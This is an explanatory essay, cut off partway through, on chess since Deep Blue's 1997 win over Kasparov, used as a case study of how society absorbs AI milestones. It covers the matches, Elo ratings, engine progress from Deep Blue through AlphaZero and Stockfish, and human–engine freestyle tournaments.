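# Chess after Deep Blue as a Guide to How AI Milestones Are Absorbed

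## The 1997 match and the pattern that followed

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997, in New York, it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion since 1985, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match (a win counts one point, a draw half). It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at tournament speed. Chess programs, known as engines, have become much stronger since, and people still play chess, watch it and compete with one another for titles.

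The match is a standard example of a milestone in artificial intelligence (AI), a publicly recognised event in which a machine matches or beats the best people at a task. Absorption is how a society responds to a milestone, meaning which activities people continue, stop or redefine. Society has had almost thirty years to absorb the chess milestone, so people who want to know how it will respond to more general AI often look at chess first.

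### Why chess counted as a test

People wanted a chess machine before computers existed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, the engineer who designed Deep Blue's chips, traces the wish to 1769. That year the Turk, a supposed automaton with a human player hidden inside, appeared at the Austrian court. In 1952, the British mathematician Alan Turing worked through a chess program on paper because he had no computer to run it on.

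Chess suited the purpose because its rules are exact, checkmate is indisputable, and there were already human players of every level to test a machine against. The game also has far too many possibilities to solve by listing them all, so it seemed that playing well must require more than patience. Hsu explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that AI researchers and cognitive scientists thought a computer playing as well as the best human might have "penetrated the essence of intelligence".

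That hope weakened well before 1997, though chess remained the test. Early programs tried to imitate human thinking, but in the late 1970s the program Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might get further. Hsu's project began with the question of what would happen if someone made the best chess machine of the day a thousand times faster, and he says his team did not think it was building an intelligent machine.

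In January 1988, a questioner in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster, the highest title below world champion, before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990). Deep Thought, their predecessor to Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in tournament play that same year.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue followed a design that the American mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, up to some limit. It gives each position at the limit a number, higher when the machine stands better, and then works backwards. On the machine's turn, a position takes the highest value among the positions it can lead to. On the opponent's turn, it takes the lowest, because the opponent will presumably pick the move that is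 worst for the machine. The program then plays the move with the best value.

Once a chess program finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the program look about twice as far ahead in the same time if it examines the strongest moves first.

The rest was largely a matter of scale. The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special-purpose chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In a typical search twelve plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), a master processor handled the first four plies, all 30 processors shared the next four, and the chips finished the last four. Along forcing lines, where one side has few sensible replies, the search could reach about 40 plies.

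IBM advertised that its machine searched 200 million positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million during the match for searches longer than a minute, with speeds near 200 million typical of quiet positions. The difference hardly matters next to the human rate, which *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts at two positions a second.

Besides searching quickly, Deep Blue had to judge which positions were good. It did this by adding up the values of the features that its chips detected on the board. There were about 8,000 features, ranging from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated judgements about king safety, and Campbell and colleagues created and tuned the large majority by hand. Much of the knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster whom IBM hired. He played the machine daily, taking back his own moves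 until he found one that exposed a weakness.

Beginners' books advise placing a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way, but Benjamin pointed out that it is sometimes better to line pieces up on a closed file and open it at the right moment. The team programmed in a bonus for keeping that option, and Hsu credits it with much of the pressure on Kasparov in the second game of the 1997 match.

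### The two matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. That version, which had 216 chips, won the opening game. It was the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had worked out what the machine did badly, and he won the last two.

| Kasparov's points | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Total |
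|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1996 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| New York, 1997 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2½ |

IBM more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but its team spent most of the year between the matches improving how Deep Blue evaluated positions. The computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat, who followed the games in New York, report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts still predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner.

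Kasparov won the first game comfortably. In the second he defended passively, his position steadily worsened, and he resigned. Online analysts then found that he could have drawn the position he resigned, and his team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. The next three games were draws, and he missed a win in at least one of them.

The sixth game lasted less than an hour. On his seventh move Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, and he resigned on move 19. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves, while Hsu thinks he gambled. Commercial programs of the time undervalued the resulting attack, and an international master later beat all of them from the same position. Deep Blue's settings, by contrast, gave king safety so much weight that it evaluated its position as about a pawn ahead after giving up the knight.

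### The accusation and the refused rematch

After the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. He pointed to the second game, in which it had passed up a chance to take pawns with its queen and instead played a quiet bishop move that shut down his counterplay. He thought only the best players in the world would find that move. Yet Deep Blue had also overlooked a draw at the end of the same game, which seemed inconsistent with such deep play.

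Schaeffer and Plaat explained the bishop move and the missed draw by how deep the machine searched. It spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its usual allowance, because the value of the queen move fell as the search went deeper. The search was deep enough to find the bishop move's advantages but stopped a few plies short of the draw. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Silver (2015) tested the position before the bishop move with modern engines. They rated Deep Blue's line higher, but also found that White could take the queen route first and still win.

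This shows that a machine could find the moves, but not that Deep Blue found them unaided during the game. IBM withheld the full records that Kasparov asked for during the dispute and published logs only later. Kasparov has since dropped the accusation. In his memoir *Deep Thinking*, he writes that he was wrong about the second game and would "owe the Deep Blue team an apology". The user dkl quotes the passage at length in *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a thread on a computer-chess forum.

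Kasparov wanted another match at once. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay for *Time*, he proposed ten games over twenty days, winner take all, with someone other than IBM as organiser. IBM's team would not commit. The Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* quotes one of its scientists as saying, "There are a lot of great chess players." In September IBM ended the project. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," a spokesperson told the press. Keene, who had bet on that outcome, reports in *Blue funk* (1997) that Kasparov compared the company to an investor cashing in.

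In a reader's comment under Silver's article, Benjamin gives a less dramatic explanation, that IBM had nothing to gain from playing again. That seems right for the company, which estimated that it had received $500 million of free publicity. But Hsu kept looking for a way to arrange a third match. According to *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000), which gives Hsu's side, he had given up by January 2000 and said in an open letter that Kasparov had in effect backed down.

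The contest ended at one match each, which left open who was stronger in 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They added that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify.

Kasparov also kept his title, though Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that this was only because the match had not been for the championship. Alex Yermolinsky, the 1996 United States champion, declared Deep Blue the fourteenth world champion, but the chess-history page *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue* records this as a minority opinion. The chess world recognized Vladimir Kramnik, a Russian grandmaster who beat Kasparov in 2000, as the fourteenth champion.

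The human chess championship is an early case of status competition surviving an AI milestone. In status competition, people compete for rank relative to each other rather than to produce the best possible result. Someone who wanted only the best possible moves had reason to follow the machine instead, but the championship ranks people, and a stronger machine did not change anyone's rank.

### How chess measures strength

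Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating is a number computed from game results, and the gap between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect against the other. For player A, with rating Ra, against player B, with rating Rb, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating before the rematch as 2820. Against a grandmaster rated 2620, Rb − Ra is −200, and dividing by 400 gives −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over ten games, Kasparov should score about 7.6 points and his opponent 2.4. The formula does not predict how many of those points come from wins or draws.

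After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the change. With K at 10, a common value for top players, Kasparov would gain 2.4 points by beating this opponent, lose 2.6 by drawing and lose 7.6 by losing. Ratings therefore settle only over many games. They are also meaningful only within a group whose members play one another, which complicates comparisons between engines' ratings and people's.

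The rematch was a milestone because the public recognised it as one, but six games were too few to measure the players' relative strength well. Deep Blue scored 58 per cent, which corresponds under the formula to a lead of a little under 60 rating points. If Kasparov had held the draw in the second game and the other results had been the same, the score would have been 3–3 and the estimated lead zero.

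### Four claims and an analogy

The usual story of chess after Deep Blue combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Engines kept improving.** In 2003 Kasparov could still tie short matches against commercial programs. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts today's engines at about 3600 Elo. Rating lists and matches can test this claim.
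2. **People kept playing.** Kasparov (2010) remembers "doomsday scenarios" in which the public would lose interest in chess once machines were better at it. Fischer (2026), in *30 years ago*, calls the game more popular than ever, but gives no figures. The claim needs counts of players, audiences and money, and those counts would also have to show who or what brought the people in.
3. **Rank among people kept its value.** This does not follow from the second claim. Chess could have lived on as a pastime while its titles stopped meaning anything, for instance if nobody could tell a player's own moves from an engine's. Some people compare chess to footraces, which survived the car. Kasparov calls the analogy spurious, because cars do not help anyone run faster, whereas engines do affect how well people play. Rank may therefore have kept its value while the skill behind it changed.
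4. **Public attention moved on.** By 2005 Hsu was calling the contest "a done deal" that no longer interested the press much. Newspapers and polls can show whether that was so, and whether people stopped caring or came to see the result differently.

The chess analogy extends these claims to other fields. After engines overtook the best players, people kept playing, still valued their rank among themselves, and soon stopped treating the machines' superiority as news. Under the analogy, society will react in much the same way when AI overtakes people at other tasks.

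## How far engines have moved ahead, from rating lists and matches

Engines kept improving after 1997, and within about ten years they had clearly overtaken the best human players. Volunteers have run millions of games between engines and used the results to calculate ratings. Some leading engines also played strong grandmasters in public, mostly between 2002 and 2009. These games are far fewer, but only they directly compare engines with people.

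### How testers build a rating list

A tester first fixes the hardware, the thinking time and the opening moves. Without set openings, engines might repeat the same few games, so many testers start each game with an opening from a prepared collection, called a book. The two engines often play each opening twice, swapping colours.

Each engine plays a range of opponents. CCRL, a volunteer group that runs several lists, normally plays 30 games between each pair and avoids pairings where one engine is rated about 400 points higher. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger engine will score 91 per cent, so another game adds little information.

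Finally, a program finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. The results determine only the differences between ratings, so someone has to choose the overall level. Pohl (2026), who tests new versions of the free engine Stockfish, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings relative to that.

With 3,000 games per version, Pohl's margin of error is about 8 points either way. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, an accurate comparison of top engines typically takes tens of thousands of games. Hobbyists can play that many. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reports that another of the lists is based on more than 2.1 million games.

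### Four decades of steady gains

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list goes back to 1984. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts took the list's best engine at the end of each year up to 2018 and looked for sudden jumps, measuring each in years of progress at the usual rate. It found no jump worth ten years or more. One in 2008 was worth four years, and the rest of the record was very regular.

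Chess engines usually gained about 50 Elo points a year, according to Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The rate has stayed about the same since. The best program of 1984 was rated 1631. In May 2023, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) listed a new leader at 3610, an average gain of 51 points a year over 39 years.

The commercial programs on the list gained about 50 points a year both before and after the 1997 match. Deep Blue was never on the list. The public saw the match as a sudden event, but engines had been approaching the champion's level at a nearly constant rate.

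The 2008 jump had two causes. The Swedish testers moved to much faster computers, which raised the average program by 120 points, and at the same time they added a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dismisses the jump as an artefact of the Swedish list. But Grace found large jumps at about the same time on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so at least part of the jump was real.

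Grace also shows that a list's ratings are only loosely tied to anything outside it. In 2012 the ratings of all the top engines on one list fell by about 200 points at once, though the engines were as strong as before. The testers had presumably changed their method.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. It counts from 1957, when a program supposedly played at about 800 Elo, a typical beginner's rating, though the diagram that rating comes from gives no source. It counts to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list. Kasparov's best rating was 2851, and the highest any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. *A closer look at chess scalings* dates superhuman play a year earlier, with a different engine.

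### Hardware and software

Chess engines have improved because faster computers search more positions in the same time and better programs use each search more effectively. Grace attributes about half of the gains up to 2013 to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy.

A later experiment had a similar result. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. With eight times as much computing, the old version closed 189 points of the rating gap, but it needed about 32 times as much to match the new one.

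Hardware's 189 points are either 50 or 30 per cent of the full gap, depending on who measured it. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list, where each version had met many different engines. It was 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of Stockfish played one another. The lower share seems fairer, because the 189 points also came from games between versions of Stockfish. All the games in the experiment were fast, though, and the split might differ at slower speeds.

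Extra speed also adds less strength as the search gets larger. In *A closer look at chess scalings*, Stockfish 8, from 2016, played itself with half the thinking time, then half of that, and so on. Halving the time lowered its rating by 14 points when it started from 17.5 million positions a move, and by 335 points when it started from 8,500.

The same experiment produced an estimate that Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Then-current engines on home computers did not reach that level until about 2006. Better programming alone would thus have brought a 1997 home computer to Kasparov's level, without special chips like Deep Blue's. The estimate adds up a series of gaps in strength between copies of one engine, and such gaps tend to come out too large, so Stockfish 8 may have been stronger on the old machine than estimated.

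Much of the improvement in software comes from skipping bad moves. A typical position offers 20 to 40 legal moves. In deep searches, Stockfish 15.1 effectively searches about 1.5 of them at each ply, according to the project's FAQ. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, shows that Stockfish 10 has to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 plies. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the progress, because a program that skips more moves examines fewer of the possible lines on the way to a given depth.

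### AlphaZero and self-play

In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a chess program given no human knowledge of the game beyond its rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by playing against itself. Deep Blue and Stockfish had both relied on features that people chose and tuned.

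AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. From a position, the network computes a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The adjustable values were random at first. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The program played a game against itself. Before each move it simulated many continuations, favouring moves that the network rated as likely and promising and that it had not yet tried often.
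2. It counted how often the simulations had chosen each move. Because the simulations looked ahead, the counts were generally a better guide than the network's first guess.
3. After the game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the counts.
4. The adjusted network played the next games.

In symbols, the adjustments reduce the quantity

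l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it, so (z − v)² measures the estimate's error. The proportions π come from the simulations and the probabilities p come from the network, so −π · log p is large when the network gives a low probability to moves the simulations favoured. The last term discourages needlessly large adjustable values, θ.

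DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times at a minute a move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It searched only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed the search to the most promising lines.

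A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Some of that lead probably came from the conditions. Stockfish ran 64 parallel searches, or threads, but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Its FAQ now recommends half a gigabyte for just eight threads, even in games that allow each side little more than a minute in total. Measurements in *Useful data* show that a severe shortage of this memory can lower an engine's strength by tens of Elo points. In 2018, DeepMind reported in *Science* on a longer match that gave Stockfish better conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of about 50 points.

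AlphaZero's gain in strength was about one year's normal progress, so it barely changed the trend. Its method was new. The same program also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the board game Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first to show that one program could be both general and strong.

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt its method as a free engine, Leela Chess Zero. In May 2023, Leela became the first engine to pass 3600 on the Swedish list, with a rating of 3610. That rating was provisional because Leela had played only 297 games by then.

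### A small network inside Stockfish

Large networks like Leela's need graphics processors to run well. Stockfish runs on a computer's ordinary processor and evaluates tens of millions of positions a second, which leaves no time for a large network. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a small network first used for shogi.

Stockfish's earlier evaluation worked much like Deep Blue's. NNUE instead uses a neural network to compute a value from basic facts about the position, essentially which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes only a few of these facts, so the program keeps its calculations from the previous position and updates only the affected parts. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a test, the search ran 46 per cent slower and the engine lost about 68 Elo points.

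Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations from moderate-depth searches. The network learned to approximate the result of such a search without running one. Stockfish then used these better estimates in its usual alpha-beta search.

Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network halved the engine's speed, to a little over 50 million positions a second. Its better evaluation of positions more than made up for the lost speed. In 60,000 fast games against the old evaluation, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish 12 came out that September, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, attributes most of its gain over version 11 to the network.

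In practice, the Stockfish and Leela projects have since partly merged. Stockfish 18's developers trained its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Stockfish, which grew out of decades of hand-tuning, now gets much of its chess judgement from Leela, which learned by self-play.

### Recent versions and longer games

Stockfish 18 appeared in January 2026. According to its release notes, it gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, about four times Deep Blue's average. Version 19 was out by early September and gained up to 44 points over version 18, according to the Stockfish announcement.

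These are best cases, and the gains are usually smaller when the engines have more time. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tested each version at three speeds. In the slowest games, each side had 2 minutes and 24 seconds plus 1.12 seconds a move, which is very fast by human standards.

| Elo gain between Stockfish versions | 8 s + 0.08 s a move | 60 s + 0.6 s a move | 144 s + 1.12 s a move |
|---|---|---|---|
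| 8 to 18 (2016–2026) | 521 | 348 | 356 |
| 11 to 12 (2020, first with NNUE) | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 17 to 18 (2024–2026) | 31 | 10 | 27 |

Over the whole decade, Stockfish gained about 56 points a year in the fastest games and just under 40 in the slower ones. The figures for a single release are less reliable, judging by the uneven bottom row. Pohl's test games are much longer, with 30 minutes for each side plus 5 seconds a move. In them, version 18 leads version 17 by 29 points, and version 19 leads version 18 by 30.

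Draws explain much of the shrinkage in engines' rating gains, so smaller gains don't necessarily mean that engines are running out of room to improve. With more thinking time, strong engines make fewer mistakes, and games from balanced openings nearly always end in draws. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Under the Elo formula, the winner leads by only about 60 points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390.

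Testers reduce draws by starting games from openings that favour one side. In Pohl's latest 27,000 games, White won 9,835 and Black won 40, but 63 per cent were still draws. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 from both balanced openings and openings that favour one side.

| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | 10 s + 0.1 s a move | 60 s + 0.6 s a move |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from balanced openings | 108 Elo | 72 Elo |
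| Lead from unbalanced openings | 165 Elo | 164 Elo |
| Extra time version 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

When games started from unbalanced openings, the newer engine's lead hardly changed as the games got longer. The lead grew when measured by how much extra time the old version needed to match the new one. Newer engines are still clearly better at finding good moves, but they have fewer chances to turn that skill into wins in balanced positions.

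Stockfish is also no longer far ahead of its rivals. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists an engine called Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. The difference is within the margin of error, and four other engines are within 25 points of the top.

### From even matches to clear defeats

After Deep Blue, IBM stopped competing in chess, leaving ordinary commercial engines and a few purpose-built machines to play leading grandmasters. The main matches went as follows.

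| Place and date | Person | Engine | Person's score | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 | 4 |
| New York, January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 | 3 |
| New York, November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 | 2 |
| London, June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½ | 5½ |
| Bonn, November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 | 4 |

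Before his match in Bahrain, Kramnik could practise against the program, which IBM never let Kasparov do. He led by 3 points to 1 after four games, then blundered a piece in the fifth and lost the sixth after an ambitious knight sacrifice.

Kasparov won one game and lost one in each of his matches against Deep Junior and X3D Fritz. Against X3D Fritz, he wore 3D glasses to view a virtual board and spoke his moves aloud. The two champions and the three engines finished level over 18 games, five to six years after Deep Blue's victory.

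The English grandmaster Adams was ranked seventh in the world when he played Hydra, a machine in Abu Dhabi that combined ordinary processors with programmable chips. He lost five games and drew one. That November Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion of the international federation FIDE, beat Fritz in a team event in Bilbao. His win is the last known by a person against a leading engine at normal tournament speed without a handicap.

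In 2006 Kramnik again received the program, Deep Fritz, in advance. He could also watch its stored opening moves on a screen while the engine was following them. Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary computer with two processors and searched about eight million positions a second, a small fraction of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik drew four games and lost two. In one loss he overlooked that the program could checkmate him on its next move.

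Adams and Kramnik scored 2½ points out of 12 in their matches against engines in 2005 and 2006, which corresponds to a deficit of about 230 Elo points. Twelve games are too few to make that estimate reliable, and Adams was weaker than either champion. But the results agree with the Swedish list, on which engines passed the best human ratings in 2005 or 2006.

Engines therefore took roughly a decade to overtake the best human players, from Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov in 1996 to Kramnik's defeat in Bonn. In between, an engine might win, lose or tie depending on the opponent, the hardware and the rules. Dating the change to May 1997 makes it look much more abrupt than it was.

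In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won nine of its ten games at a tournament in Buenos Aires and drew the other. Its results corresponded to a rating of 2898, although it searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had searched about 6,000 times as many.

### What a gap of 768 points means

A player at Carlsen's record of 2882 would be 768 points below an engine rated 3650, which is close to the top of the Computer Chess Index. Dividing that gap by 400 gives 1.92, and ten to the power 1.92 is about 83. The player's expected score is then 1/(1 + 83), or about 1.2 per cent. If that score came entirely from draws, the player would draw about once in 42 games and lose the rest.

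But Carlsen earned his rating against people and the engine earned its rating against other engines, so the two ratings are not on the same scale. Putting them on the same scale would require many games between people and engines, including some that people won or drew. The Stockfish FAQ therefore calls rating the engine on a human scale "almost impossible". The same problem arises between strong and weak engines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, which shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much.

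The overall level of ratings on an engine list is also partly a matter of convention. Stockfish 18 is rated 3553, 3627 or 3665 on the Computer Chess Index, depending on the speed of the games, and 3875 on Pohl's list. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman compared two lists in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* and found that they matched at around 3500 but differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur standard. An error of 200 points would matter a good deal here, since the person's expected score would be 3.7 per cent against an engine rated 3450 and 0.4 per cent against one rated 3850.

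Some testers are trying to connect the scales. The Computer Chess Index (2026) entered several engines on Lichess, where people play chess online, and compared their ratings there with its own. The gaps between engines were smaller on Lichess by a factor of about 1.8. If that held for the imagined match, the 768 points would shrink to about 420 and the person's expected score would rise to 8 per cent. The index has not adopted the conversion as a final calibration, and Lichess ratings are not tournament ratings, but the comparison is a reason not to take a large gap on an engine list at face value.

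Draws add another uncertainty. Silver and colleagues note that, as far as anyone can tell, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. To draw with an engine, a person therefore only has to avoid a losing mistake for the whole game, and a cautious opening with White may help. The Elo formula does not account for how hard someone is trying for a draw, and under it a person's expected score keeps falling as the engine's rating rises. But someone who can hold a safe position against an engine rated 3500 might hold it nearly as often against one rated 3700.

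Draws between engines can distort the figure the other way, because they compress the ratings at the top of a list. A small lead there may hide a larger difference in how well the engines exploit a person's mistakes. The 1.2 per cent suggests that the engine would win nearly every game, but it is not a reliable forecast of how many draws Carlsen would get.

### Playing at odds

Handicap games provide a rough measure of the gap between two players without a common rating scale. In these games, the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece, or gives the opponent another advantage, such as a few free moves. The gap is roughly the handicap that makes their chances equal.

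In 2007 Rybka played eight games against the Estonian-born grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won 5½ to 2½. In January 2016 the American Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, faced Komodo, an engine that Kaufman helped develop. Komodo gave up a pawn in two of the four games. In another it gave up a rook for a lesser piece, and in the last it let Nakamura make several moves before it started. Nakamura drew the first three games and lost the last.

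Giving up a knight was still too large a handicap for Komodo in 2020, when the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1 over six games at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. So against grandmasters at fairly slow speeds, the fair handicap for the engines of that period was more than a pawn and less than a knight.

Ordinary engines are not at their best when giving odds. They assume perfect replies, and against those a player who is a knight down loses whatever happens, so an engine has little basis for choosing a difficult position, where a person might go wrong, over a simple one. Leela's developers have since trained networks specifically for odds games, and these tend to avoid exchanges and keep the game complicated. From 2024, versions playing without a knight were beating grandmasters on Lichess in games of a few minutes. People do better against them when they have more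 time to think.

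## Tournaments for people working with engines

Some tournaments have let players use engines during their games. A player and an engine working together are called a human–machine team, or centaur. For some years the best teams probably played better than the best people or the best engines alone, but that advantage has become hard to find. In correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and may consult engines, top-level games now almost always end in draws.

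### Advanced chess in León

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster who later became the world's top-ranked player. Each player used a computer with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. They called the format Advanced Chess. Kasparov writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he hoped it would produce the highest level of chess ever played.

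The engines mainly protected the players from tactical blunders. A player could use his engine to check a move for consequences he might have missed, which left him more time for planning. But neither man had long to consult his machine under the time limit, and Kasparov thought the games were far from perfect.

A month before the León match, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without engines. With engines in León, they tied 3–3. Kasparov concludes that the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games can't establish that, but it is plausible, because a player who overlooks more tactics gains more from an engine that finds them. No engine played alone in León, so the match could not show whether a player with an engine was stronger than the engine alone.

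### The freestyle tournaments

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments were eight online events held from 2005 to 2008. Entrants could use any engines, any number of computers and any human help, and some engines played alone. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the events, and the magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran them on Playchess, a site belonging to the German company ChessBase. The later "Freestyle Chess" brand is unrelated and refers to Chess960.

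Teams of people and engines dominated the first tournament, which ended in June 2005. According to Kasparov, Hydra, a machine that had decisively beaten Michael Adams in London that same month, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners, Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, were ordinary club players with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. They entered as "ZackS" and used three home computers.

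In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with engines and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½ to 1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some of their opponents were 1,000 Elo points stronger. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would score about one point in 300 games if neither used an engine. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping. He denied it and added that it would not have mattered under freestyle rules, since "only the moves they played count."

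### What the people did

The winners describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or because the engines' recommendations matched. Each man then explored different candidates on different machines. When one of them found a promising line, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations from the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew what kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, and they analyzed past the depth at which an engine would normally have stopped.

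They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. Before the third game of the final, Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of games on Playchess. Opening books listed a position on move 16 as fine for Black, but he had found a strong pawn advance for White in a recent correspondence game. By the time the final game reached that position, ZackS had gained two minutes on the clock from the time added for each move, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. They inferred from his slow replies that he was no longer playing prepared moves.

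On move 23, nearly all of ZackS's engines ranked a quiet pawn move first. The team moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They played the engines' pawn move one turn later. Fritz still rated Black's position slightly better a few moves after that, but White won. It was the only decisive game of the final.

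The method had limits. In an earlier match, ZackS ran out of time to assess a knight sacrifice, chose a poor bishop move and came close to losing. In the next game they had the better position, but argued about how to continue and missed the best move.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote about freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* (2013), later described the person's job as deciding what to do when the programs' recommended moves differed. One engine might be better in closed endgames and another in defence. The person followed whichever engine suited the position, or gave the engines more time to analyse the moves in question.

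Kasparov concluded from the 2005 result that weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players with a machine and a worse process. The comparison with strong players rests on little evidence, since ZackS won one game of the final and drew three. The winners' process also included a great deal of chess knowledge, particularly about openings, that their ratings did not reflect. The tournament does show that engines had made ordinary playing strength much less important.

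### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

One surprising winner is weak evidence about teams in general. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops statistical tests for cheating, examined the moves from all eight tournaments. His study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), has 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves by one competitor, usually from a single event. The data also include the León events of 1998 to 2002, correspondence championships and many games between engines.

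Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 as the judge. It searched each position to a depth of 19 plies, and he compared its choices with the moves played, using three measures:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with the judge's choice.
- **Raw average error** is the value lost per move by the judge's estimate. If the judge rates its own choice at +0.50 pawns and the move played at +0.30, the error is 0.20.
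- **Scaled average error** gives less weight to errors when one side is already ahead. Players, and especially people, make larger raw errors in such positions.

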